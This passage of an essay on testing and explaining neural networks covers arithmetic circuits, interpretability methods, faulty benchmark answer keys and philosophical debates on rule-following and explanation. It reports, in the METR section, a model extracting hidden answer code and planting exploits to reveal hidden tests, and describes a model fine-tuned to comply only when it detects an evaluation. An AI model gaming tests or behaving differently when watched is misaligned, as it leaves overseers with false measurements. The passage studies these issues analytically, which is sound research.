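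The outcome has limited importance for testing, because a program that stored all 3,481 answers would match either network's perfect record without using circles. Some trained networks don't use circles either. Only 34% of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer networks met their strict criterion for a circular arrangement, and some of the others placed the numbers along a line. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless calls the circle a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, and *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports trigonometric addition in a network that produces its answers as images. These are generalisations from a sample of networks, so they don't establish how a new network will work.

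### Arithmetic in language models

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models complete problems such as "226 − 68 =". They focused on Llama3-8B, which has about 35,000 times as many weights as the network that adds modulo 113. No number in the problems or answers exceeded 1,000.

The researchers used a technique called activation patching to find which parts of the model mattered for solving "226 − 68 =". They ran the model on a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and saved the output of one part. They then inserted this output while the model worked on "226 − 68 =". If the right answer, 158, became less likely, or 38, the answer to the other problem, became more likely, the part had affected the result.

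A few parts of the model copy the numbers and the minus sign to the position where the answer will appear. Neurons in the second half of the layers then raise the scores of possible answers. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, are enough to produce most of the effect, and many follow simple rules. One neuron, for example, responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. An answer such as 158 gets the top score because many neurons each raise its score a little, though none of them picks it out alone. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They conclude that the models neither follow a general algorithm, such as subtracting column by column, nor remember each problem.

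Suppose, for illustration, that one group of neurons in such a model favours answers between 150 and 180 and another favours answers that end in 8. Together they leave 158, 168 and 178. If the neurons that should distinguish between these three respond too weakly, the model may wrongly answer 168. But a child who subtracts in columns and forgets one step of borrowing will also answer 168, so this mistake alone isn't enough to identify the method that produced it.

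These rules might explain why some models tested on the altered school problems were worse at adding large numbers, since rules tied to particular ranges would be of little help outside them. This is only a guess, because the researchers studied different models and located the relevant parts using problems that those models had answered correctly.

The parts they found account for 96% of the model's performance by a measure called faithfulness. To calculate it, they replaced everything outside those parts with its average value over many problems, then compared the right answer's score with the highest score any answer received. The result is 1 if the right answer still came top and lower if another answer beat it, even narrowly, so 96% faithfulness is not the same as getting 96% of the problems right.

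The individual rules are also approximate. A computer program matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one rule, but it counted a match whenever the problems that most strongly activated a neuron overlapped by more than 60% with those that fitted the rule. This is good evidence that simple rules account for much of the network's behaviour, but the explanation is much less complete than the one for the small network, where the researchers could replace most neurons with formulas and lose almost no performance.

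### A guarantee that explains nothing

Formal verification uses a computer to prove that a network has some property. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues write in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) that most earlier verification work concerns local robustness, such as whether any small change to a particular image can alter the label the network gives it.

The earlier weighted sum of 10,000 brightness values, each with a weight of 1 or −1, shows how such a proof can work. Suppose a network labels an image "dog" if the sum is above zero, and one photograph has a sum of 150. Changing every value by at most 0.01 can lower the sum by at most 100, so no such change can alter the label. This short calculation covers infinitely many altered images, including ones an adversary might design.

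But the proof establishes only that the label stays the same. It doesn't establish whether the network relied on the dog's ears or on the grass behind it, or even whether the photograph shows a dog rather than a cat. It also covers only one photograph, so a network could pass this check on every image in a test set and still be vulnerable on a new image.

### Shorter proofs from knowing the mechanism

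Gross and colleagues wanted to prove a claim about a network's accuracy on all its inputs. They trained 151 small transformers, which differed only in their random seeds, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴ possible sequences, about 16.8 million, so the researchers could run each network on all of them. The average accuracy was 99.92%.

Running a network on every possible sequence proves its accuracy, but the proof is very long. To find shorter proofs, researchers studied how the networks work. The attention step gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number one smaller, so the largest number in the sequence usually gets most of the weight. The network then copies the number with the most weight to the output.

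The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies that use this knowledge to different degrees. Each strategy calculates a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

| Proof strategy | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Use the way the network divides into parts | 95.3% | 34 million |
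| Also use what the parts do | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, with a cruder way of bounding sums | 34.9% | 2 million |

The proof of the 95.3% guarantee shows that if a network is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on more complicated ones. The even shorter proofs use the fact that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size, so they can treat many small numbers as a group instead of checking each one.

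The guarantees get weaker because the proofs assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. Suppose it leaves out three small effects that nearly cancel in the real network. Unless someone can prove that they cancel, the proof has to add them up as though they all pushed towards a wrong answer. In one case, this made the calculated error orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the guarantee was worthless. Gross and colleagues expect the problem to get worse in networks with more layers.

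Shorter proofs generally left less of the network's behaviour unexplained. The researchers couldn't shorten the part of the proof that deals with copying, apparently because they didn't know how the weights produce copying. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be stronger for networks that matched the simplified description more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents such proofs as a way to grade explanations. A more accurate explanation gives a stronger guarantee, and a simpler one gives a shorter proof.

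A guarantee of at least 70% accuracy is not much use to someone who only wants to know how accurate these networks are, when the true figure is over 99%. Testing a random sample of 18,400 sequences would usually give a figure within one percentage point of the truth. But a sample can be unrepresentative by chance, and a correct proof removes that risk. If a proof guarantees 95.3% accuracy, the network can't fail on more than 4.7% of the possible sequences, even if a hidden condition triggers the failures.

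All of this work was on one-layer networks that perform a very simple task. The proofs gave the researchers no major new insight into how the networks work, and nobody knows whether the method can be extended to large language models.

### What an intervention can show

Most explanations of large networks depend on interventions such as activation patching. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that researchers often draw stronger conclusions from these interventions than the evidence allows. If removing part of a network changes its answer, that part matters to the answer, but several accounts of what it does may still fit the evidence. For example, the neurons that affect a subtraction might calculate the result or only pass on the minus sign.

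Removing a part can also disrupt others. In zebra finches, temporarily silencing one brain region immediately stops the birds from singing, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover their song. The sudden silencing had disturbed other regions that depend on the silenced one, so the loss of song did not show that the silenced region produces it.

Removing part of a language model may have little effect even if that part normally does important work, because later layers can partly make up for the loss. The amount of compensation varies from input to input, so the part can look important on one set of problems and unimportant on another. Results can also depend on what researchers put in the part's place and how they measure the effect. For example, a faithfulness score could change if researchers used values from another problem as replacements instead of average values.

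It isn't always clear what the parts are, either. A popular tool called a sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's internal activity as a combination of many simpler patterns, or "features", which are often easier to interpret than neurons. But Hu and colleagues point out that the same activity can be divided in many ways, and that training the tool again can produce different features. They see more promise in looking for what stays the same across these descriptions. In some language models, for instance, the overall algorithm stayed fairly constant during training while the parts that carried it out changed.

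Better tools may make some of these problems easier. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), notes that by mid-2024 sparse autoencoders could extract features from models with billions of weights. It also says it is unclear whether current methods are suitable for the serious failures that behavioural tests miss, and lists false confidence from partial understanding among the risks. Researchers who extracted millions of features from a model would still have to work out how the model uses them.

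### Testing the explanation

An explanation of how a large network works is also a generalization from a sample. Nikankin and colleagues tested their explanation on 100 problems for each of the four arithmetic operations. Even if it had held for all 100 additions, the rule of three would support only the claim that it holds for at least 97% of similar additions. It might not hold at all for numbers above 1,000 or for sums in word problems.

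This limits how well internal studies can detect hidden conditions. Researchers who can see a network's weights have information that a black-box tester lacks, so Srivastava's limits don't apply to them. But suppose some neurons become active only under a rare condition that none of the researchers' test problems meets. Patching those neurons won't change the network's answers to those problems, so the researchers will probably leave them out of the explanation. The explanation could then score 100% on faithfulness, and the network could still fail whenever the condition holds.

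A better check is to use the explanation to predict something that wasn't used to form it. The Pizza account, for example, correctly predicted which differences between the two numbers would cause errors when all but one circle was removed. In language models, Nikankin and colleagues switched off the neurons for one rule at a time and compared accuracy on problems that fit the rule with accuracy on problems that don't. If the rule describes what the neurons do, accuracy should fall mainly on the problems that fit.

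Both tests use a damaged network, which may behave differently from an intact one. Predicting the intact model's mistakes would be more convincing. Researchers could find subtractions where the known rules barely separate 158 from 168, predict that the model will sometimes answer 168, and then test it. They would also need comparison problems that are just as hard for someone subtracting in columns, because forgetting to borrow also gives 168. If the model failed much more often on the problems where its rules are weak, this would support the explanation, and users would know which subtractions to double-check.

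## The standard of correctness that testing takes for granted

The subtraction 226 − 68 has one right answer, so anyone can mark a language model wrong for writing 168. For most tasks, someone has to decide which outputs are correct and put that decision into an answer key, a checking program or instructions for a marker before testers can count errors. A mistake at this stage changes the network's measured reliability even though the network itself is the same.

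### Twenty-four faulty tasks

τ-bench, the simulated airline desk from the tests of 15 models, marks a run by comparing the airline's database afterwards with the state it should be in. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Princeton's *Benchmark* lists incorrect answer keys, ambiguous descriptions and contradictions in the airline's policy. Other tasks referred to past dates, which made the requested action impossible.

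Leaving out the 24 tasks raised the agents' accuracy. It also improved their measured calibration, which is how well their stated confidence matches their success rate. Suppose an agent's stated confidence is 90% on each of 50 tasks and it completes 45 of them, so it is well calibrated. If faulty keys mark ten of those successes as failures, its measured success rate falls to 70%, and it looks overconfident by 20 percentage points.

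Consistency did not reliably improve. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that gives the same right answer in all five runs is marked wrong all five times, so its consistency score is the same as it would be under a correct key.

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read the records of what agents did on the airline tasks. They concluded that, because of errors and ambiguities in the tasks, the results had understated by nearly 50% how often leading agents succeed in five runs out of five.

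Faulty answer keys can also change which method looks better. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) compares ways of running GPT-4o on the airline tasks, including function calling, in which the model issues commands in a fixed format, and self-reflection, in which it reviews its own work.

| Method | Success on all tasks | Success without the tasks that had wrong answer keys |
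|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 42.4% | 55.3% |
| Self-reflection | 44.8% | 51.7% |

The order reverses, though this is weak evidence about the two methods. Judging by the percentages, the researchers left out 16 tasks for function calling but only 14 for self-reflection.

A correct answer key can still be too crude. *Veritas* (2026) reports that in 24 airline tasks in τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, the reference solution changes nothing in the database. (These are different tasks from the 24 mentioned earlier.) If a customer asks for a refund that the policy forbids, for instance, the database should stay unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes just as one that politely explains the policy does.

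### One model, three time horizons

Testers can correct a wrong answer key once they notice it, but they have a harder problem when people could reasonably disagree about what counts as success. METR (2026) faced this problem in June when it measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time.

METR counts a model as cheating when it raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

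| How METR scored the runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard practice | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | – |

The model's behaviour is the same in every row. A company that wants software written as instructed would count a stolen answer as a failure. Someone who wants to know what the model can achieve by any means might count it as a success, although finding a hidden answer shows skill at exploiting tests, not at completing projects that take a person 270 hours. Leaving the runs out also affects the estimate, because it removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks and so stretched the interval to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

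METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Each interval covers only the uncertainty that remains once a scoring method is chosen, so the range of 5 to 40 hours in the first row does not reflect the differences between rows. More runs would narrow each interval but would not show which scoring method to use.

### Which answers are the mistakes?

In both cases people could argue about the marks because they had some idea of what the tasks were for. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke asked what makes one standard right rather than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out the argument, which Kripke drew from Ludwig Wittgenstein.

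Suppose a woman has never added a number as large as 57. She now works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different operation, "quus":

x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

All her past answers fit quus as well as they fit addition. If she meant quus, she should have answered 5, and 125 is a mistake. She may protest that she learned a general method, such as counting two heaps together. But the sceptic can reinterpret "counting", and any further instruction, in the same way.

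This resembles underspecification, in which networks with the same test scores behave differently on new inputs. Kripke's problem is more fundamental, because the sceptic grants that the woman knows everything about her past behaviour and her own mind, and still asks what fact makes it true that she was adding.

One proposal is that a person's dispositions, meaning the answers she would give if asked, settle what she means by "plus". But these dispositions are finite, since most numbers are too long for her to grasp in a lifetime, and they include dispositions to make mistakes. In the encyclopedia's example, Smith regularly forgets to carry and answers 28 to 19 + 19. If his dispositions settle what he means by "plus", then he means an operation without carrying, 28 is correct, and he could never make a systematic mistake.

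The small network that adds modulo 113 shows how this applies to testing, because testers can record every answer it is disposed to give. Suppose one such network gives the expected remainder for all but three pairs. It may be adding with three mistakes, or perfectly computing a function that differs from addition on those pairs. The complete record fits both descriptions. Tracing the weights wouldn't show which is correct either, because they produce those three answers as regularly as the others. Kripke similarly argued that whether a calculating machine is malfunctioning depends on the program its designer intended, so inspecting the machine alone can't settle the question.

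Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply the argument to language models in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*. They compare the training data to the woman's past sums and argue that success on a finite set of new examples does not establish that a model has learned a rule. The models they tested were nearly perfect at adding numbers of the lengths seen in training, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Six published remedies delayed the collapse but did not eliminate it. Barman and colleagues would have expected a gradual decline if the models knew the rule and only lacked memory or precision.

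The sudden collapse is reasonable evidence that these models don't use a general method of addition. But the researchers could call the answers wrong only because they had already chosen addition as the standard.

### What a person would answer under ideal conditions

Some philosophers try to distinguish a person's mistakes from the rule she follows by idealising her dispositions. Simon Blackburn compares her to a fragile glass, which is disposed to break if struck on Alpha Centauri, even though nobody will ever take it there. She might likewise be disposed to give the right sum for numbers too large for her to grasp. Paul Boghossian replies that the glass could reach Alpha Centauri without changing, whereas the person might need a brain the size of the universe. With such a brain she could also beat the world chess champion, but nobody would conclude that she has the potential to do so now.

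Jared Warren's version, which concerns mistakes, holds that a person means addition if she stably answers with the sum when she is clear-headed, so that other answers become a vanishing share of the total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that someone who meant a deviant function but kept mistakenly giving the sum would also fit this description. To exclude this case, Warren would have to specify that the person means addition, which is what he set out to explain.

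Idealising achieves even less for a neural network. Testers can rule out a faulty chip or a truncated input, but a network with fixed weights has no equivalent of tiredness or drunkenness to rule out. If it mislabels a photograph, it normally does so every time, even under perfect conditions. An idealised network that labels the photograph correctly would need different weights, and nobody can tell which changes to the weights are improvements without already having a standard of correctness.

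### What a mechanism is for

Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, looks for the standard in history instead. The purpose of a heart is to pump blood, because hearts still exist today as a result of past hearts pumping blood. Past hearts also made a thumping sound, but this doesn't explain why hearts survived. A damaged heart that can't pump still has the purpose of pumping, so it can fail at it.

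Male hoverflies intercept passing females by following a simple rule. If the image of a target is at angle a from the centre of the fly's retina and moves across it at v degrees a second, the fly turns by

a − v/10 ± 180°.

An image at 60° that moves at 100° a second requires a turn of 130°. Millikan then invents a "quoverfly" rule, which is the same as the simple rule except that the fly does nothing if the image moves in one direction at between 500° and 510° a second. If no male ever met a female at such a speed, both rules fit every past success. Millikan even supposes that all normal hoverflies have a blind spot at these speeds, so that the quoverfly rule describes their behaviour perfectly. A fly that sits still at these speeds is still failing, because its ancestors caught females by turning as the simple rule requires, and the exception contributed nothing. Similarly, the fur lining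 of a red coat explains why it is warm, and the colour adds nothing to the explanation.

This gives a standard that can differ from everything the fly is disposed to do, which neither Blackburn nor Warren could provide. But Millikan acknowledges that the argument assumes the quoverfly rule really is the simple rule plus an exception. A sceptic who denies any objective difference between a simple rule and a complicated one can raise the same doubt again.

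A mechanism can have several purposes and fulfill one while failing at another. When a male hoverfly darts after a pebble or a distant bird, it follows its turning rule exactly but doesn't catch a female, which is what the turning is for.

Purposes can also come from learning. If a rat eats soap and then falls ill, it will avoid anything that tastes like soap, because rats have inherited a mechanism for avoiding foods that preceded illness. On Millikan's account, avoiding soap becomes one of the rat's purposes even if the soap was harmless and a virus caused the illness.

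### Whose purpose counts for a network

Training gives a network a history somewhat like this. The training algorithm keeps changes to the weights that bring the outputs closer to the labels, so we can ask what a part of the network did that led training to keep it. The training objective is therefore a candidate for the standard of correctness.

This standard is often a poor one. In the earlier example of skin photographs, responding to the doctors' ink marks helped a network match the labels, so on this view the network is working correctly when it calls a harmless mole cancerous because someone has circled it. Mislabelled training data would be like the rat's soap, since the network would acquire the purpose of repeating the mistakes. The objective also scores outputs only on the training examples. Barman and colleagues note that one can try to read the objective as a disposition that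 also covers new cases, but Kripke's sceptic will then ask what makes it a disposition to add.

Judging the network by its designers' purpose avoids the problem with the ink, because the developers wanted to find cancer and used the labels as a substitute. Kripke also thought that we use the designer's intentions to tell when a machine has gone wrong. But designers' intentions can be vague. The team behind a spam filter may never have decided whether a newsletter counts as spam if the recipient signed up for it years ago and now ignores it.

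Users may need something different from what a test counts as correct. SWE-bench tests whether models can fix problems in real software projects, and it counts a solution as correct if it passes the project's tests. Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that the projects' maintainers would reject half of the solutions that pass. Similarly, when Epic's sepsis alarm identifies a patient who is already on antibiotics, that counts as a success at detecting sepsis, but it does little for a hospital that wants to treat patients earlier.

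The users' purpose is the best standard for judging reliability in use, since users rely on the network to do a job. The training objective is more useful for explaining why the mistakes occur where they do. Testers risk counting errors by one standard and reporting the result as though they had used another.

The choice also matters for adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes that fool a network. If the goal is to find dogs, a network that labels an altered dog "cat" has made a mistake. But Ilyas and colleagues showed that some of the invisible patterns in such images help to predict the labels of normal images, so a network that uses them is doing what its training rewarded. The philosopher Cameron Buckner, in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020), asks whether patterns like these are real features that people can't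 see or artefacts of the way networks process images. Scientists might learn something from real features, while artefacts would be more like lens flare in a photograph. Accuracy on ordinary images can't show which they are, because an artefact that reliably accompanies cats would also help to identify cats.

### Deriving the standard from the task

An analysis of the task can supply a standard of correctness without reference to the network's outputs. David Marr distinguished three levels of understanding a system: what it computes and why (the computational level), the representation and algorithm it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the algorithm. The shopping conditions that led Marr to addition belong to the computational level.

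Those conditions also rule out quus for a cash register. An empty basket should add nothing to the bill, so an empty basket and a $68 coat should come to $68, but 0 quus 68 is 5. A register that charges $5 for them is wrong even if it has always done so and its designer is happy with it.

Kripke's sceptic could still ask what makes the word "nothing" mean what it does. Kripke's answer, as Barman and colleagues summarise it, is that a way of continuing to apply a rule is correct because it survives a community's practice of correction. They point out that a test compares a model only with a benchmark, which is a fixed record of earlier judgements. τ-bench illustrates the difference, since almost half of its airline tasks were faulty and researchers found this only by checking them later.

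Task analysis can also predict mistakes if it starts from the task a network was trained on instead of the one people give it. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) does this for large language models, based on their training task (predicting the next word), the distribution of their training text and their architecture. It predicts that a model will do better when the right answer is a probable piece of text, even on tasks where probability should make no difference.

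The researchers tested this with a cipher called rot-13, which moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "hello" becomes "uryyb". The decoding procedure is the same for every message, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words and only 13% when it was an improbable one.

Bayes' theorem shows how such an effect can arise. Suppose a model has processed the coded letters imperfectly, and the resulting evidence favours the true message over a more ordinary sentence by 20 to 1. If the ordinary sentence is 100 times as common in text, it becomes the better guess by 5 to 1. The model would then replace the strange but correct message with the ordinary one.

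This is better evidence than an explanation invented after the fact, because the researchers derived the pattern from the training task and then looked for it. The pattern also held in o1, a model OpenAI had optimised for reasoning, which the same group tested in 2024 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* The model did much better than earlier ones in many cases, especially on rare variants of common tasks. But it was still more accurate, and needed less text to reason, when the answer or the task was probable. o1 is now two years old, so this doesn't show how large the effect is in the reasoning models of 2026.

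The analysis explains success less well than errors. *Embers of Autoregression* calls it remarkable that systems trained to predict words can decode rot-13 at all. The training task suggests why decoding would be useful, since a network that can decode a coded message on a web page will better predict the solution that follows it. But this applies equally to strange messages, so a perfect predictor would decode them all. The mistakes come from the training task combined with the limits of a particular network, and analysing the task doesn't reveal what those limits are or how the network decodes the messages it gets right.

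The cipher's definition, not next-word prediction, determines whether a decoded message is correct. This would be true even if every page on the web gave a wrong solution.

### Conforming to a standard and following it

Even when people agree on a standard, a network can meet it in every test while following a different one. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) makes this argument about alignment, meaning whether a system follows the norms its developers intended. Its central theorem is that if two hypotheses about the norms behind a system's behaviour imply the same behaviour in every situation a test covers, the test cannot show which is true. Passing the test shows only that the true hypothesis is one of those that would have passed.

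The proof is short because the theorem assumes most of what it concludes, namely that two such hypotheses exist. To show that the assumption is realistic, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply perfectly when its input explicitly signalled an evaluation but less reliably when the signal was only implied. This shows that developers can build such a model, but it does not show that ordinary training produces one. Santos-Grueiro adds that behavioural tests can still find violations and measure compliance in the situations they cover.

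A further result limits how far behaviour can differ between tests and use. Let I measure how much the agent's observations reveal about whether it is being tested. The probability of any action can then differ between the two settings by at most

√(2I).

If I is 0.02, the limit is 20 percentage points, and if the observations reveal nothing, the behaviour can't differ at all. That would remove one obstacle to testing, but a system that behaves the same everywhere could still follow an unintended standard, such as giving whatever answer its markers will like.

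Santos-Grueiro also describes an invented grid world in which an agent must reach a goal without stepping into lava. In all 1,000 test layouts, guardrails surround the bridge across the lava, but in use they are present only half the time. Three different agents would pass the test. The first avoids lava in any layout. The second steers by the guardrails and gets lost without them. The third tries to save steps and takes a risky shortcut whenever there are few guardrails.

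Moving to layouts without guardrails would expose the last two agents, but if both ended up in the lava, a record of who fell in would not show which one couldn't find the bridge and which one skipped it to save steps. The two may need different repairs. Training without guardrails might be enough for the agent that gets lost, but the agent that takes shortcuts can already find the bridge, so its developers would have to change what it gains by saving steps.

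## Whether regularities explain, and whether reliance needs an explanation

Three agents that cross a lava bridge for different reasons can have identical test records. An engineer who has to repair one needs to know why it crosses, but a customer who will use it only on bridges with guardrails may not care. Whether test results explain a network's success is therefore a separate question from whether people can reasonably rely on it without an explanation.

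### The argument step by step

The case for saying that test results leave success unexplained has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A generalisation drawn from tests states how success depends on the inputs and the conditions of use.
2. To explain why a system works, someone has to show what in the system produces its successes, or why what it does suits the task.
3. The same generalisation is compatible with different mechanisms and different standards of correctness.
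4. The generalisation therefore does not explain why the system works.

For example, a network that places numbers on circles and a program that stores all 12,769 answers both add any two numbers from 0 to 112 correctly, modulo 113. Someone who knows only that a system adds these numbers correctly can't tell what produces the right answers.

The first premise is hard to dispute, because a statement about a network's internal parts is not a generalisation from its inputs and outputs. The other two premises depend on what counts as an explanation and on how much the tests leave unresolved.

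The philosopher Robert Cummins takes a similar view of psychology in *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"* (2000), where he argues that psychological laws are mostly effects that need explaining. In the McGurk effect, for example, people who hear "ba" while they watch lips form "ga" often report hearing "da". The effect is regular enough to predict what the next listener will report, but it doesn't explain how the brain combines sight and sound. The finding that irrelevant clauses lower a language model's accuracy would likewise be an effect that needs explaining.

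Philosophers such as Carl Craver hold that explaining a phenomenon means describing the mechanism behind it. Millière and Buckner (2024) apply this idea to neural networks in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*. Unlike a regularity, a mechanistic explanation shows where inside the network someone could intervene to change the result. They add that writing out a whole language model as one mathematical function would describe it with complete accuracy but would not explain its behaviour. On this view, people can have every test result and every weight and still lack an explanation.

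### Explaining by a law

There is an older theory on which regularities do explain. In 1948, Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that scientists explain an event by deducing it from a law of nature and the circumstances, and explain a law by deriving it from more fundamental laws. Cummins gives the example of the law of the simple pendulum, which follows from Newton's laws of motion. For small swings, the time T that a pendulum of length L takes to swing there and back is

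T = 2π√(L/g),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A pendulum one metre long therefore takes about two seconds, and on Hempel's theory this deduction explains why.

Hempel later extended the theory to laws that make an event probable but not certain. Gemma2-9b-it got only 22% of the school mathematics problems right when they contained an irrelevant clause. If it gets the next such problem wrong, then under the extended theory this regularity and the presence of the clause would explain the error, because together they made it likely.

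Few philosophers still defend the theory, because it has well-known counterexamples. For example, someone can also use the pendulum equation to deduce the length from the two-second swing. That deduction is just as valid, but the swing doesn't explain why the pendulum is a metre long. Similarly, a tester might infer from an unusually low score that someone had blurred the images, but the score wouldn't explain the blur.

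It is also doubtful that many test findings are laws. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, lists some regularities that researchers can predict. For example, more computing power tends to improve performance, and networks retrained on new data forget what they had learned. But these predictions typically hold only in closely related settings, whereas the law of gravity applies to both a falling stone and the Moon's orbit. The slope relating old and new accuracy on CIFAR-10 didn't even hold for another collection of photographs.

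Even if we accept Hempel's theory, the regularity explains only individual wrong answers. To explain the regularity itself, we would have to derive it from something more fundamental, as physicists derived the pendulum law from Newton's laws. Nobody has done this for the effect of irrelevant clauses, so Hempel's theory gives only limited support to the view that test findings explain why a network works.

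### Answering what-if questions

Test findings have a better claim to explain something under James Woodward's theory, interventionism. As Millière and Buckner summarise it, X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, while everything else stays fixed. We then explain something by showing what would have happened if things had been different. The gas laws explain in this sense why a heated balloon grows, without mentioning molecules, because they imply that half as much warming would have made it grow about half as much.

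Woodward's theory also accounts for improbable failures better than Hempel's does. The model o1-preview got 93% of the altered school problems right when they had no irrelevant clause and 77% when they had one. On Hempel's theory, these figures can't explain why it failed on a particular problem with a clause, because the model was likely to get it right. On Woodward's theory, the clause helps to explain the failure because it raised the chance of failing from 7% to 23%.

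A finding qualifies as an explanation only if someone changed the relevant factor and little else. Sorting the findings from earlier experiments by this standard gives quite different results from sorting them by how useful they are for prediction.

| Finding | What changed | What-if question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant clauses lower accuracy on school problems | Researchers added a clause | Would the model have done better without the clause? |
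| Networks trained on repainted images classify mostly by shape | Researchers repainted the training images | Would different training images have changed which cue the network prefers? |
| A classifier's overall error rate rises from 0.3% to 4.1% | Rare inputs became common | What would the error rate be with another mix of inputs? |
| New names and numbers lower accuracy | The numbers also became larger | None about new numbers alone |
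| Agents fail more often on tasks that take people longer | The tasks differed in many ways | None about length alone |
| Networks that do better on old photographs also do better on new ones | Nobody changed one score independently of the other | None about the effect of one score on the other |

Further experiments can move a finding up the table. Długosz and colleagues partly did this for the altered numbers by accounting for their size. Mittal varied the length of one kind of task, which comes closer to isolating the effect of length than METR's comparison of different tasks does.

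The findings that qualify under Woodward's theory explain differences in success. The irrelevant clause explains why a model miscounted Oliver's kiwis when it would probably have counted them correctly without it. It doesn't explain how the model gets the right answer when the clause is absent, just as the gas laws don't explain how a gas pushes on the balloon. So the theory refutes the claim that test findings explain nothing, but not the narrower claim that they don't show what produces a network's successes.

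The same theory also applies inside a network. Removing the five frequencies from the network that adds modulo 113 is also an intervention, and it shows what would happen without them. The difference between a behavioural and a mechanistic explanation is then whether someone changes the input or a part of the network.

### What demand ratings explain

Zhou and colleagues claim that their ratings of what questions demand allow causal explanation as well as prediction. In their example, a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. They would predict that the system will fail and explain the failure by its second ability, which is two levels too low.

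This explanation is partly circular. Abilities are calculated from past successes and failures, so saying that the system failed because its ability was too low partly repeats that it usually fails on such questions.

But the explanation has content, because it attributes the failure to one demand and not to the other three. If it is right, rewriting the question to lower the second demand from 4 to 1 should let the system succeed, while lowering the third from 1 to 0 should make little difference. Zhou and colleagues mention that the method lets people reason about such changes. Rewriting many questions, changing one demand at a time, would test whether the explanation is causal. Accurate predictions on existing questions are weaker evidence because the demands are moderately correlated, so a question that is hard in one way is often hard in others.

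The ratings are more convincing as explanations of benchmark scores. Zhou and colleagues found that many benchmarks have too few easy or hard questions for the ability they are meant to measure, or also require other abilities. Some are difficult mainly because they pack many simple tasks into one question. Suppose a model gets 98% of simple sums right and its errors are independent. If each question contains ten sums and all ten must be right, the model will get about 82% of the questions right. Someone who overlooked the number of sums might wrongly conclude that the model was bad at harder arithmetic. The number of sums explains the lower score, but it doesn't explain how the model adds.

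### How much behaviour leaves open

The third premise, that a generalisation fits many mechanisms, is true of most findings taken one at a time. Millière and Buckner give the example of false-belief tasks, which test whether someone can work out that a person will look for an object where she left it, not where it is now. In 2023, one study found that GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-old children, but another found that it did much worse when the tasks were changed slightly. Even a model that passed every variation might do so by combining patterns from its training text, while a child reasons about other people's minds. Psychologists can interpret a child's score because they have some idea of how children do the task, and that idea may not apply to a language model.

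Several findings together can rule out more mechanisms than any one of them alone. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) calls the division between behavioural and mechanistic methods "at best, misleading". Researchers need to study behaviour to learn what needs explaining, and unusual cases and patterns of failure can reveal which algorithm a network is using. Mechanistic studies also depend on behaviour, because researchers usually learn what a part of a network does by altering it and observing the output.

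Facts about a network's size can also help. If a network correctly adds thousands of random pairs of 20-digit numbers in a row, it can't be looking the answers up, because there are about 10⁴⁰ such pairs, far more than any network could store. The tests and the storage limit together rule out one mechanism without anyone examining the network's internals.

Williams and colleagues still distinguish describing a regularity from showing how it arises. They criticise researchers who neglect behavioural evidence, which is compatible with the claim that a single regularity doesn't identify a mechanism. That claim would be doubtful if experiments on behaviour alone repeatedly identified mechanisms that researchers later confirmed inside networks. The mathematicians who worked out the Pentium's faulty table entries did something similar, but they had a short list of known division methods to choose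 from.

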